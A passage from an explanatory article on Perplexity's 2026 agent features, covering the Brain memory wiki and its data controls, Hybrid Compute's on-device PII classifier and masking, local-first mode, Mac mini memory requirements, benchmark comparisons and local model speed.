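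LongMemEval-V2, a benchmark that Wu, Ji and colleagues released in May 2026, would be a more demanding test. Its 451 questions draw on records of up to 500 earlier agent tasks and test whether memory helps an agent become experienced with particular websites. A similar independent test of Brain, with some deliberately outdated entries, would be more useful to customers than another average from Perplexity.

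### Where the memories are and who controls them

For cloud tasks, the sandbox that receives the wiki is on Perplexity's servers. Information from a file on the Mac can therefore remain in the cloud as part of a memory after the task ends, even if the owner later deletes the file.

*How Perplexity memory works* gives the clearest account of the controls. Mane, who writes for supermemory, another seller of memory software, checked Perplexity's help pages on 16 October 2026. Users can browse, edit and delete every Brain entry on the Memory page in Computer. Turning Brain off stops it from writing new knowledge but apparently leaves existing entries in place. Brain ignores incognito sessions, so they are the simplest choice for a task that should leave no memory.

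Mane describes no way to export the wiki. A user could copy the text by hand, but the links to past sessions would not work in another agent. The more information Brain stores about the shop, the more the owner would lose by switching to a competitor.

When a user deletes an entry from the ordinary Memory feature, Perplexity may keep a log of it for up to 30 days, partly to stop the system from recreating it. It is unclear whether Brain has the same protection, so a cautious owner would delete the original session as well as the entry. According to Perplexity's listing for Computer's Slack app, the company stores data indefinitely but deletes it on request or 30 days after a user closes an account. These terms may not apply to Brain.

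Perplexity may also use what customers store to improve its models. According to DeleteMe, the setting that allows this for searches and chats is on by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts. Mane found that Perplexity's help article on Memory says turning the setting off also covers memories, while the article on Brain describes the setting as covering only searches. Perplexity should clarify this, because a Max subscriber who turns the setting off could reasonably believe that doing so protects everything. The company promises never to train models on Enterprise customers' memory content.

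An Enterprise organisation owns the memories its members create, and employees who leave lose access to them. A project can also have a shared Brain, so colleagues don't have to make the same correction twice, but a wrong correction spreads to everybody's reports. Sugue reports that teammates also share context, files and instructions within a project, but it is unclear whether they do this through Brain.

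As of October, Brain was still a research preview available only to Max and Enterprise Max subscribers. TestingCatalog had expected it to also support Perplexity's search product and possibly Comet, but Mane reports that search does not use it. In *Perplexity Computer, Going Into 2027*, Karo (2026) counts Brain among the main additions to Computer since February, but lowers the product's privacy score because consumer data retention is on by default.

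Perplexity does not appear to have explained whether Brain works in local-first mode, in which the model and agent run on the Mac. If it does, the agent would need a copy of the wiki on the Mac or permission to fetch pages from the cloud, and it would have to keep any new lessons on the Mac or send them to Perplexity's servers. Before relying on the correction about competitor B in that mode, the owner should run one report and check which site the prices came from.

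## How sensitive steps are kept on the Mac

Until September 2026, Personal Computer generally had to send at least part of the shop owner's price list to a cloud model to work with it, so keeping a document out of the cloud meant keeping it from the agent too. Many shops could accept that, but lawyers with client files and clinics with patient records often could not.

Perplexity's Hybrid Compute lets one task use both frontier models in the cloud and a smaller model on the Mac, provided the Mac has an Apple chip and enough memory. Private material is supposed to go only to the smaller model.

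### The plan in June and the product in September

The design changed direction before release. Under the June plan, a compact local model would automatically divide each request between the device and the cloud, so users would not have to choose, according to Riethmüller's *Perplexity automatically distributes AI computing power between device and cloud*. The Next Web's *Perplexity built an “air-traffic controller” that decides in real time* reported that Srinivas presented the plan mainly as a way to cut costs. Simple work such as summarising or formatting would run on the user's processor, and harder reasoning would run in the cloud. The Decoder's *Perplexity announces hybrid AI system that decides what runs locally* reported that financial documents and health information would stay on the device.

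Cost and privacy can conflict. If the system sorts by difficulty, it would send a hard question about a medical record to the cloud, but if it sorts by sensitivity, it would keep the question on the device. Riethmüller noted that Perplexity had not explained how the local model would recognise sensitive data, or which metadata might still reach the company's servers.

In the September release, a task starts in the cloud with a frontier model and moves to the Mac when a step involves sensitive data. MacTech, which reproduces a Perplexity fact sheet, contrasts this with Portable Computer, where a task starts on the user's hardware and moves to the cloud only with permission.

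| | Original design, March | Plan, June | Hybrid Compute, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a task starts | Cloud | User's machine | Cloud |
| What divides the work | Cloud orchestrator | Compact local model | Cloud orchestrator, while a classifier on the Mac checks what leaves |
| Who decides about sensitive data | The user, by limiting which files the agent can open | The system | Usually the user, after the classifier has flagged something |
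| Where a model reads private files | Mostly the cloud | The user's machine, if the local model keeps them there | The Mac, unless the user shares them |

A frontier model is probably better at dividing a complicated task than a model small enough to fit on a Mac, but the change also means that the cloud receives the request itself. Under the June plan, a request that the local model could handle alone might never have left the Mac. The September design sends something to the cloud every time, so privacy depends on the check that the Mac makes beforehand.

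### From the classifier to the local model

*Your files stay put* (Nuñez, 2026) gives the fullest account of the steps. The orchestrator in the cloud breaks the task into parts. It assigns web research, long-range planning and heavy reasoning to cloud models, and anything that involves private files or actions on the device to a sub-agent on the Mac. Before the Mac sends anything to the cloud, a component called the Privacy Gate checks it for personally identifiable information (PII). MacTech says the check covers prompts, tool outputs, memory and logs.

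The gate relies on a *PII classifier*, a small model that marks personal details in text. OpenAI, which has released a similar model called Privacy Filter, explains that such a model labels a whole text in one pass instead of writing an answer word by word. The main reason to run the filter on the user's device, according to OpenAI, is that a filter in the cloud would have to receive the unfiltered text first.

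Perplexity's *pplx-pii-masking*, the published version of the classifier, has about 600 million parameters and nine categories: people, account numbers, web addresses, dates, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, secrets, and other PII. The model calculates 37 scores for each token. Each category has four scores (the token begins an item, continues it, ends it, or is the whole item), and the remaining score is for belonging to no item. A decoder then picks the most likely valid sequence of labels, so it can't mark the end of a phone number without first marking its beginning. A separate part of the model gives the whole conversation a single sensitivity score.

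The classifier accepts up to 4,096 tokens at a time, or roughly 3,000 English words, so the app must split longer documents. A piece from the middle may lack the heading that identifies a column of digits as account numbers.

Accounts differ on what happens after the classifier flags something. MacStories says the app alerts the user, who can send the step to a local model or let a cloud model use the data anyway. Cult of Mac's *Perplexity Hybrid Compute splits AI tasks between your Mac and the cloud* says the gate can run the step locally, mask the details, refuse the action or ask for consent. Passwords and other credentials, card numbers and government IDs get the strictest treatment, so presumably the gate withholds them without asking. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between cloud and local AI* says that before work starts, users can also review the files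 the gate has selected to keep on the Mac, in case it has missed one.

That review at the start probably matters more than any later alert. In one of Perplexity's demonstrations, an agent spent about 40 minutes updating a confidential financial model and slide deck with no human input, so either someone must have decided beforehand what could leave the Mac, or the gate followed a standing rule. Companies can set such a rule for all their staff. A shop owner who runs tasks overnight would need one too, or the work would stop the first time a name was flagged.

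If the user chooses the Mac, a sub-agent there does the step with the local model. "None of those tokens go to the cloud," said Jon Staff, who leads Perplexity's Mac and iPhone engineering, in a briefing that Nuñez attended. By September the Mac also had a sandbox, which reports of the spring version had not described. It uses Seatbelt, a framework built into macOS, to block local actions beyond the agent's limits until the user permits them. Local work uses no credits, but orchestration in the cloud still does.

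If the user chooses the cloud, the step works much as it did before September. A spokesperson told Nuñez that Perplexity does not use usage data for "post training", a later stage in preparing a model, but had not yet given specifics for accounts outside Enterprise.

### How stand-ins work

Masking lets a cloud model work on a step without receiving the personal details in it. In the description Hall quotes, the Mac replaces names, addresses and account numbers with stand-ins, then restores the originals when the answer comes back. If the shop owner wants help replying to an angry customer, the cloud model might address the reply to "Customer 1", and the Mac would put the real name back before the owner reads the draft.

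The example script that Perplexity published with the classifier replaces every person's name with the same label. If an email mentions two customers, both get the label PRIVATE_PERSON, so no program could tell from the answer which name belongs where. The Mac app must therefore use more specific stand-ins, such as numbered labels or invented names.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind. The software encrypts the digits of a phone number but keeps the spacing and length, so the result still looks like a phone number. Only the user's device can decrypt it. For a name, the software uses a secret key to pick an invented replacement and records the pair in a table on the device. When the cloud model's answer contains the invented name, the software uses the table to restore the original. The key changes with each session, so the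 cloud provider can't easily tell that the same customer has appeared in two sessions.

*Veil-Then-Reveal* can move every date in a document by the same number of days, which keeps their order and the gaps between them. If the software replaced each date independently, a delivery could appear to arrive before the order. In tests, the system found 97.9% of the personal details and protected 95.2% of those it found, or about 93% of the total if the two rates can be multiplied. It restored the originals almost perfectly. The paper does not guarantee protection for details that the detector misses, or against a reader who identifies a person from context.

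Masking can also make the answers worse. Rijo (2026), in *Anonymizing prompts cuts OpenAI's GPT-4o mini retrieval score by 60%*, reports that GPT-4o mini's score for answering from retrieved documents fell from 0.80 to 0.32 in tests when tags replaced the personal data. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost an average of 6.9 points across 11 benchmarks. Deleting the personal data did more harm than replacing it with tags. Both models are older, and realistic stand-ins should do less damage than identical tags because a model can still tell two people apart.

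Stand-ins don't work when the task depends on the real value. If the Mac replaced the shop's real price of $24 with an invented $31, the cloud model would compare the wrong price with the competitors' prices. The Mac has to make that comparison itself or send the real price.

### The pottery shop demonstration

Perplexity demonstrated almost exactly this case to reporters. A pottery shop's founder, in an Uber, starts a marketing analysis from an iPhone. Computer asks permission to access the Mac in the studio, which has to be on and running Perplexity. A local sub-agent then analyzes the shop's private data while cloud agents look up competitors' public prices, and Computer combines the results.

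Nuñez describes the private data as customer interviews and revenue figures, while MacStories describes it as pricing data that never left the Mac. The demonstration may have included all of these. For a private price list, the data would divide as follows:

| Information | On the Mac | In Perplexity's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| The founder's request | At least the part about local files | Yes |
| Competitors' public prices | Yes, if the comparison happens there | Yes |
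| The private price list | Yes | No, according to Perplexity |
| The result of the local step | Yes | Perplexity has confirmed only that the step's own tokens stay local |
| The finished analysis | Probably | Possibly, especially if the founder reads it on the phone |

The classifier runs on the Mac, so it can't check the request in the first row before it reaches the cloud. In this demonstration, the request starts on an iPhone and reaches Computer before Computer contacts the Mac. If the founder types "our mugs earn us only 12% now", that sentence is uploaded without the Mac checking it. The iPhone app may have its own check, but the reports mention only the one on the Mac.

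Computer also has to combine the public and private prices, either on the Mac or in the cloud. If it sends the competitors' prices to the Mac, the local model can compare them with the private prices without uploading anything private. If the cloud orchestrator combines them, it needs the private prices or something calculated from them. Staff's description of a step that runs entirely on the Mac fits the first arrangement better. But according to the fact sheet, Computer completes both kinds of work within one task and returns a single result, which it could assemble in either place.

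A founder in an Uber will presumably want to read the analysis on the phone, so any private figures in it have to go from the Mac to the phone. Perplexity could encrypt them so that only the founder's own devices can read them, but none of the reports describes such encryption.

### How much the classifier misses

A detector's *recall* is the share of the sensitive material that it flags, so low recall means leaks. Its *precision* is the share of the flagged material that is sensitive, so low precision means false alarms.

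*pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, Perplexity's model card for the Apple-chip version of a June 2026 classifier, reports that the classifier had a precision of 41.1% and a recall of 74.8%, counted by character, on 13,479 documents. Compressing the model to 779 megabytes for use on a Mac barely changed either number.

Suppose those documents contain 1,000 sensitive characters. With a recall of 74.8%, the classifier flags 748 of them and misses about 250. Those 748 make up 41.1% of everything it flags, so it flags about 1,820 characters in total (748 ÷ 0.411), and more than half of them, about 1,070, are harmless.

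The missed characters may be whole names or only the ends of long addresses, and either can be enough to identify somebody. The model card also reports F1 scores, which combine precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and are high only when both are high. The classifier's F1 score was 53.0 when counted by character and 47.0 on a stricter measure that counts an item only if the classifier marks exactly the right stretch of text.

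When the classifier flags something harmless, the user answers an unnecessary question or gets a weaker result from the local model, but when it misses an account number, the number goes to the cloud without anyone deciding that it should. A cautious designer would therefore accept more false alarms for higher recall. The decoder's bias settings could probably shift the balance that way, but the detector already raises so many false alarms that there is less room to do this. Users who see too many pointless questions will stop reading them, as people do with approval requests.

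### Why the same classifier scores 53 and 95

The classifier also scored an F1 of 95.0 on the 47,728 validation documents of the ai4privacy collection, according to the same model card. The card does not give precision and recall separately, but an F1 that high requires a recall of at least 90%. The classifier therefore missed at most about 95 of every 1,000 sensitive characters, and about 50 if it wrongly flagged as many characters as it missed.

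The main reason for the difference is probably that the ai4privacy documents are easy. *REDACT* (2026), which introduces a harder benchmark in 25 languages, points out that ai4privacy covers 23 languages but uses text generated from templates, which limits variety. A template might always put a name after "Dear" and an account number after "account". A detector can learn these patterns, especially if it trained on other documents from the same collection, and then fail on an email where a customer signs off with a nickname. The Perplexity model card doesn't describe the classifier's training data or the documents in the harder "v3" test.

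*P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an independent example of the same effect. Two existing detectors, Presidio and GLiNER, used together, missed 2.3% of the identifiers in medical and banking prompts built from templates, but 22.8% of those in real questions that people had typed to a chatbot.

Test sets also differ in what they count as sensitive. One may mark every date, and another only dates of birth. *REDACT* adds that no earlier public benchmark records whether a text really discloses a detail or only mentions it hypothetically, partially or in already redacted form. Some of the classifier's 1,075 "harmless" characters may therefore be details a user would have wanted it to catch, and some of the 250 missed characters may not matter to anyone.

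Neither test closely matches the invoices, spreadsheets and half-finished emails on the shop owner's Mac. The result on the harder documents is the better guide to unfamiliar text, because the software can't rely on a template there. The version in the Mac app may have improved since June, and the user's review can catch some of its mistakes. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), which presents another detector, advises using that detector as one part of a larger privacy system because it can still miss identifiers. The same advice applies to Perplexity's classifier.

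### Confidential facts that name nobody

Even a perfect PII classifier would miss much of what a business wants to keep private. One line in the shop's price list reads, "Blue mug, sells at $24, costs us $9, from Northfield Clay." It doesn't name a person or contain an address or account number. The "secret" category probably covers things like passwords and access keys, which have a recognisable form. A classifier can't tell from "$9" that the figure is confidential, since the same characters could come from a public website.

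The supplier's name may be the most valuable fact in that line, and detectors are often weak on organisations. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) tested a detector on prose full of private details. It caught every email address, phone number and US social security number, but missed 6.0% of other addresses, 12.3% of people's names and 25.9% of organisations' names. Perplexity's classifier has no separate category for organisations, so the gate would detect "Northfield Clay" only if the classifier counted it as "other PII".

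The price list may be safe anyway, depending on which account of the system is right. Nuñez writes that the orchestrator gives anything touching private files to the sub-agent on the Mac. If so, the list stays there because it is a local file, whatever the classifier detects in it. In the MacStories account, the classifier's alert prompts the choice between local and cloud, so a list that triggers no alert could be uploaded without a question being asked. The demonstrations fit Nuñez's account, since Perplexity said that revenue figures stayed local even though they contain little PII. Users may also be able to correct an omission when they review the files at the start. A company's administrator can set a policy on sensitive data, but the fact sheet doesn't say whether the policy can cover things like profit margins.

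### What a local result can reveal

Even if the gate works and the price list never leaves the Mac, the local model's answer can disclose an exact private price. For example, the local model might compare the prices and return one line to the orchestrator: "Our blue mug costs 20% more than competitor B's." If the orchestrator has already found through web research that B charges $20, it can calculate that the shop charges $20 × 1.20, or $24. In general, if the public price is *c* and the reported difference is *d*, the private price is *c*(1 + *d*).

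Vaguer results each reveal less, but they can be combined. If the orchestrator receives only the results that the shop's mug costs more than competitors' mugs at $20 and $22 and less than one at $25, the price must be between $22 and $25. With enough competitors, the range becomes narrow. The mug's price is probably on the shop's website anyway, but the same method can narrow down a supplier's discount or a trade price that the shop has agreed to keep secret.

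The Privacy Gate covers tool output, so it should check such a result before it leaves the Mac. But a percentage, like a price, is not a personal identifier. The classifier might still flag the result when it scores the whole conversation, if the model has learned to treat business figures as sensitive.

*Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* (Chung and Badhe, 2026) argues that running a model on the device determines only where the computation happens. A summary or an inferred fact can be as private as its source, and software that keeps or forwards it needs the same limits. The researchers scored the public documentation of four features from Apple, Google and Microsoft on a scale from 0 to 3. It reached only level 1 for limiting access to data and for keeping information from different contexts apart. Both researchers work at Google, which sells cloud and on-device AI, and they did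 not examine Perplexity.

Perplexity's legal demonstration has a similar weak point. A local model reads privileged case files and turns the facts into anonymous research questions, which a cloud agent uses to search for public case law. Perplexity says the privileged information never left the Mac. But someone who follows the brewing trade might recognise the client from a question about whether a brewery can cancel an exclusive hop contract after a warehouse fire, even though the question names nobody. Broader questions would protect the client better, but the search would return less relevant cases.

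One way to reduce these leaks is to send task data only from the cloud to the Mac. The cloud would collect the competitors' prices and deliver them to the Mac, where the local model would write the final analysis. The Mac would send the orchestrator only a signal that the step had finished. This works well for a price comparison, but less well when the next cloud step depends on the private result, for example if the owner wants further research on every product that costs too much.

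### Experiments with split systems

Ryu and colleagues built a system that divides the work similarly, though it starts on the user's machine, as Perplexity's June plan did. A small local model splits the request into parts and marks those that contain personal details. It answers some parts itself and rewrites others without the identifiers before sending them to a cloud model. A fixed set of patterns then blocks anything that still looks like a phone number, card number or similar identifier. Finally, the local model combines the answers and puts the user's details back in.

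The researchers compared this system, P2Skill, with other methods on 600 real chatbot queries, which contained 1,463 marked identifiers. GPT-4o was both the cloud model and the judge of the answers. With Gemma 4 E2B as the local model for the methods that need one, five of the methods scored as follows:

| Method | Identifiers that reached the cloud | Answers at least as good as the cloud model's own |
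|---|---|---|
| Replace what Presidio finds | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Replace what Presidio and GLiNER find | 22.8% | 45.2% |
| PAPILLON, in which a local model rewrites the request | 78.8% | 87.0% |
| P2Skill | 15.6% | 69.0% |
| Answer entirely on the local model | 0% | 87.7% |

Among the methods that altered the request before sending it to the cloud, PAPILLON produced the best answers but let more than three-quarters of the identifiers through. P2Skill leaked the fewest but lost some answer quality, and it still let almost one identifier in six through on queries where a program was trying to remove them. P2Skill's real performance may be slightly worse, because 100 of the test queries repeated text from the data the researchers used to develop and select it.

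Answering everything locally beat all the split systems on both measures. This weakens the case for Hybrid Compute, but the test used GPT-4o, an old cloud model, and single questions rather than long tasks with web research, where a current frontier model has a bigger advantage. Staff told Engadget that a result produced entirely by frontier models is almost always better, and that users should choose their own balance between quality, cost and privacy.

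Leakage also varied greatly with the local model. On the templated prompts, P2Skill leaked nothing with Gemma 4, 10.0% with Qwen3.5 and 66.3% with Llama 3.2. Hybrid Compute uses a separate classifier for detection, so the user's choice of local model should matter less. But the local model still writes the results that may go back to the cloud, and it could repeat a customer's name that the classifier then misses.

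*LLM-Redactor* measured how many requests a router could keep away from the cloud. Its classifier labelled 94.4% of the requests in the prose with personal details as simple enough for a local model, but only 38.0% of those about code. The requests that stayed local leaked nothing because the software sent nothing. The best argument for local steps is that when a step and its result both stay on the Mac, privacy doesn't depend on how well a classifier recognises names.

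### Screenshots and checks by the user

Data can also leave through the browser, because the screenshots that Comet sends to Perplexity's servers may show the shop's trade prices even if the price list stays on the Mac. Perplexity's published classifier reads only text, so the app would have to extract the words from a screenshot before the classifier could check it. The fact sheet doesn't mention screenshots, though its "tool outputs" might include them.

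*PrivacyGuard* (Yuan and Li, 2026) shows why private information is hard to remove from screenshots. An address may appear in full on one screen and later be split between a street box and a flat number box. A program that looks only for exact copies of the full address will miss the pieces, and a cloud model that receives several screens can put them together. On the device, PrivacyGuard links the pieces to one stored address and gives the cloud model a reference to it. The model can request a part of the address, such as the city, which the device fills in locally. In sessions of five screens, PrivacyGuard leaked 34% to 83% less than the closest earlier system.

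It also helped agents complete more tasks. In 30 Android tasks that required such references, agents using two different cloud models completed 17 and 20, compared with 8 and 7 when the software recognised only exact copies. Better privacy software can therefore also improve results, at least where simpler masking had removed something the agent needed.

Enterprise administrators can see a full record of what Hybrid Compute sends from each device. The reports describe no such record for Pro and Max subscribers, who would have to rely on the alerts and the general log of the agent's actions. Chung and Badhe recommend distinguishing controls that only administrators can see from those that give users a choice, and giving little credit to any control that outsiders can't inspect.

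Perplexity has opened the classifier to inspection, so anybody with some technical skill can run sample documents through it and see what it misses. The shop owner could ask somebody to try it on a price list with invented figures. That test would show what the classifier flags, but not what the app sends to the cloud after the local model finishes.

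## How the agent runs entirely on the Mac

With Hybrid Compute, the shop owner's request always goes to the cloud, because the orchestrator that plans the task runs there. Local-first mode, which Perplexity released on 20 October 2026, puts the orchestrator on the Mac as well. According to Hall, Perplexity says planning, reasoning and file processing can all happen on the Mac, even offline, and that files reach the cloud only when the user approves. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Perplexity Computer* that the change affects more than the language model.

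If the shop's internet connection fails, the owner can still ask the agent to find last month's supplier quotes, compare them in Numbers and write a summary in Notes. The agent can also draft a reply in Mail, but the message won't go out until the connection returns.

This mode also avoids two of the ways Hybrid Compute can leak private data. The Mac doesn't have to upload the request, and the local model doesn't have to send a private result to an orchestrator in the cloud.

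### The earlier version for Nvidia hardware

Perplexity had already released a similar product, Portable Computer, for Nvidia hardware on 25 August. The company said the software on the user's machine included an orchestrator, a planner, a tool router, a scheduler, a task queue and a search index. In the March design, Perplexity's servers handled most of these functions.

The names of these parts suggest how they would divide up a comparison of supplier quotes. The planner would turn the request into steps, and the tool router would pick a tool for each one, such as a file search or a short script. The task queue would hold the waiting steps, and the scheduler would decide when each one runs. The search index would let the agent find every file that mentions blue mugs without opening all the files. It is unclear whether the Mac app uses exactly the same parts, but something on the Mac has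 to do these jobs for the agent to work offline.

Tom's Guide explains that Portable Computer also includes an inference engine (the program that runs the model), a harness, a sandbox and connectors, so users don't have to find and configure them. When the local model can't reliably handle a step, the software asks for permission to send only that step to a frontier model, and the answer comes back to the local task. Perplexity had not announced a Mac version in August, but it released local-first mode eight weeks later.

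### Which model belongs to which release

Most of the local models come from Qwen, a family of open models made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Perplexity also offers versions that it has trained further for its agent.

| Release in 2026 | Hardware | Local models |
|---|---|---|
| Portable Computer, 25 August | Nvidia | Qwen 3.8 27B, and Perplexity's version of it, PPLX 27B |
| Hybrid Compute, 1 September | Mac | Gemma E4B (a small Google model), Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, and Perplexity's version of the latter |
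| Local-first mode, 20 October | Mac | Qwen 3.6, and PPLX Pro, Perplexity's version of Qwen |

The reports conflict on which models Hybrid Compute uses. The models in the table come from MacStories, but Hall quotes a Perplexity web page with instructions for Mac users to download "PPLX Qwen 3.8 27B". That is the model from the earlier Portable Computer, so Perplexity may have reused old text or offered both models. Qwen 3.6 is more likely to be the main model on the Mac, because Voorhees also names it for local-first mode. Voorhees doesn't give its size, but it is probably the 35B-A3B model from September.

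The older model also has a technical advantage on a Mac. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, chose Qwen 3.6 over Qwen 3.8 for a coding agent that runs entirely on Macs. According to JetBrains' *Junie Can Now Run Entirely on Your Mac*, Qwen 3.8 works reliably only if it reasons at length before answering, which makes tasks about four times slower.

### How much memory a model needs

The number before "B" in a model's name is how many billions of parameters (weights) it has. A Mac has to keep all of them in memory while the model runs. The memory they take up, in gigabytes, is roughly the number before "B" times the bits used to store each parameter, divided by the eight bits in a byte.

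Developers often store each parameter in 16 bits. At that precision, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 27 × 16 ÷ 8 = 54 GB of memory, which is too much for most Macs. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits makes the model slightly less accurate but reduces this to 27 × 4 ÷ 8 = 13.5 GB. A model with 35 billion parameters needs 35 × 4 ÷ 8 = 17.5 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are close to these figures or somewhat larger. The 4-bit file in basecompute's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* is 18 GB, and wang-yang's compressed 27B version in *Qwen3.6-27B-Q4-MTPLX* is 14.57 GB. JetBrains' 27B model download is about 20 GB, perhaps because it stores some parts more precisely or includes extra files that speed the model up.

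"A3B" means that about 3 billion of the model's 35 billion parameters are active at a time. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which contains many small groups of parameters and uses only a few of them for each token. The next token may use different groups, so all 35 billion parameters have to stay in memory. The model therefore needs as much memory as any other 35B model, but far less calculation for each token. The 27B models are *dense*, so they use every parameter for every token.

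The model also needs working memory for the text of the task, and macOS and other apps need memory too. *Qwen 3.5 Local*, a user's notes on the previous generation, reports that the 4-bit 35B-A3B model uses about 22 GB. That would leave only about 2 GB for everything else on a Mac with 24 GB, the minimum for Hybrid Compute. Gemma would probably be a better choice on such a Mac.

Perplexity recommends 36 GB of memory for local-first mode, compared with 32 GB for Hybrid Compute. The 36 GB would leave about 14 GB for everything else. Local-first mode probably needs more memory because the local model handles the whole task instead of a few sensitive steps, and longer text takes up more working memory.

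### Which Mac minis have enough

Apple's latest Mac minis went on sale on 22 September. The prices below are from MacRumors' *Apple announces 2026 Mac mini* (2026), and the memory sizes are from iGeeksBlog's *Apple launches Mac mini with M6 and M5 Pro, starting at $899*.

| Mac mini | Hybrid Compute | Local-first mode |
|---|---|---|
| M6 with 16 GB, $899 | Below the minimum | Below the recommendation |
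| M6 with 32 GB, the most Apple offers | Enough for best results | Slightly below the recommendation |
| M5 Pro with 24 GB, $1,699 | Meets the minimum | Below the recommendation |
| M5 Pro with more memory, up to 64 GB | Enough for best results | Meets the recommendation from 36 GB |

No M6 mini comes with as much as 36 GB of memory, even though Apple advertised that model with Perplexity's Personal Computer as an example of what it can do. M5 Pro buyers have to pay extra for enough memory, because the $1,699 version has only 24 GB. Owners of a 2024 mini with an M4 Pro chip may have enough, since Apple sold it with up to 64 GB.

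It isn't clear whether the app will run on a Mac with less than 36 GB of memory. Voorhees calls 36 GB a recommendation, while Bonifacic (2026), in *Perplexity makes it easier to run AI workflows*, writes that a Mac with "at least 36GB" can run the tasks locally. By the calculation above, the model should fit on a 32 GB mini, though long tasks might slow it down. AppleInsider's *Perplexity Computer can run completely local on Mac, with a big caveat* (2026) says the recommendation is high enough to limit who can use the feature. In May, part of Personal Computer's appeal was that it didn't need a powerful Mac.

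Still, a Mac mini costs much less than the hardware that Portable Computer started on. Nvidia has listed the DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory, at $4,699.

### How much the local model gives up

Perplexity published a comparison of local and cloud models when it released Portable Computer. The comparison used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Each task has a written instruction, an isolated environment and a script that tests the result, according to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*. In one task, the agent fits curves to two peaks in measurements of a graphene sample. Testing with a script is stricter than having a person or another model judge the result, because a convincing but wrong answer fails.

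The local Qwen model completed 59.6% of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5, a cloud model from Anthropic, completed 82.4%. With access to advice from Opus, the local model completed 73%, closing nearly 60% of the gap. On a coding benchmark, Perplexity estimated that the combination cost $0.415 per task, compared with $0.65 for Opus alone.

The comparison supports the idea of doing most of a task locally and consulting a cloud model on the hard parts. But Perplexity ran it, and the local model was Qwen 3.8 on Nvidia hardware, so the result may differ for Qwen 3.6 on a Mac. Anthropic has also since released Opus 5.5, which could widen the gap. An offline user can't reach the cloud adviser, so their results would be closer to the 59.6% that the local model scored alone.

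Perplexity's other main test, the Local Knowledge Work Bench, is closer to office work, with 53 tasks in research, financial analysis and document creation. TechSpot reports that Portable Computer, running Qwen 3.8 27B, scored 82.6%, compared with 77.6% for Pi and 74.0% for Hermes, two other agent programs. Perplexity's own version of the model raised the score to 85.4% but used 30% more tokens. None of these percentages matches a whole number of tasks out of 53, so the scoring must give partial credit or average several runs. The results suggest Perplexity's harness is good, though the company also designed the benchmark. TechSpot gives no score for a cloud model, so these figures can't be used to measure what the user loses by staying local.

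JetBrains tested a local model, the 4-bit Qwen 3.6 27B, on Macs using a private set of coding tasks. It scored about as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and slightly below GPT-5, though its reasoning was switched off and the cloud models used theirs. Both cloud models date from 2025, so by this measure the Mac was roughly a year behind the cloud. JetBrains says users probably wouldn't notice the difference in everyday work but definitely would in complex decisions about program structure. The company was promoting its own agent, but it has no obvious interest in making Perplexity's look good.

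The gap may matter less for simple requests. Hazy Research's *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (2026), by a Stanford group that builds local AI software, argues that local models can now answer most queries people send to personal agents such as OpenClaw.

Local models are also improving quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) finds that the best open model able to run on a top MacBook Pro scored 10 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in May 2024 and 47 in May 2026. The article calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 20 doesn't necessarily mean twice the intelligence of a score of 10. The laptop had 128 GB of memory, far more than most Mac minis.

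### When a small model doesn't ask for help

Relying on the local model to request help works only if the model detects when it needs help. *System 1 agents* (2026) gives reason to doubt that it will. The paper tested how well local models call tools, which means filling in the details of an action such as a calendar entry. The models put invented values into 5.5% to 19.7% of their calls. When a request left out a required detail, they made one up in up to 62.1% of cases.

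If the owner asks the agent to draft an order for more blue mugs and forgets to give a quantity, the agent may write 50 without asking. The chance of such a mistake grows with the number of calls in a task. If 5.5% of calls contain an invented value and the errors are independent, a ten-call task has a 43% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.945¹⁰). At 19.7%, the chance is 89%. These figures are rough, because real errors probably cluster in the harder calls and some would be harmless.

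As a remedy, *System 1 agents* proposes letting the model choose values only from a list of permitted options, taken from places such as the request and the tool's rules. Such an agent can't invent a quantity. The best two agents of this kind matched or beat every local language model in the test. But they can't generate text, such as the email that goes with an order, so Perplexity could use this method only for part of the work.

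### How fast it runs

To produce a token, a model reads its active parameters from memory, so memory speed limits how fast it can answer. The M5 Pro mini can read 307 GB a second. A dense 27B model at 4 bits reads 13.5 GB for each token, which allows at most about 23 tokens a second (307 ÷ 13.5). The 35B-A3B model reads only about 1.5 GB, which would allow about 200. Other work keeps the real speed well below this limit. *Qwen 3.5 Local* reports 70 to 90 tokens a second for the earlier 35B-A3B model on an Apple chip.

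The M6 mini reads at most 170 GB a second, so its limits are about 13 and 113 tokens a second. This helps explain why a mixture of experts suits a Mac, where memory is fairly plentiful but slower than on a large graphics card. NVIDIA measured 131 tokens a second for the dense Qwen 3.8 27B on its RTX 5090, using a technique that predicts several tokens at once. JetBrains uses a similar technique on Macs and says it roughly doubles the speed.

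For an agent, however, writing is often the smaller part of the work. JetBrains found that its coding agent spent most of its time on *prefill*, the stage in which a model processes its input before it starts to answer. The same is probably true of an agent that reads 40 supplier quotes to write a short summary. Prefill depends more on how fast the chip can calculate. JetBrains sped it up by about 40% with instructions that the M5 has and the M4 lacks, so an M4 Pro mini with 64 GB may have enough memory for local-first mode and still feel slow. JetBrains requires an M5 Mac with 64 GB for its own agent, so Perplexity's 36 GB may be too little for heavy use.

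Running several agents at once is harder on a Mac because they all share one chip and one pool of memory. In the cloud, sub-agents can run on different machines. *AgBench* (2026), which compares local, hybrid and cloud agents on personal devices, found that purely local agents fell further behind cloud agents as more tasks ran at the same time. It recommends limiting the number of simultaneous tasks when reliability matters. The shop owner would therefore run the price report first and sort the Downloads folder afterwards.

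### What still needs the cloud

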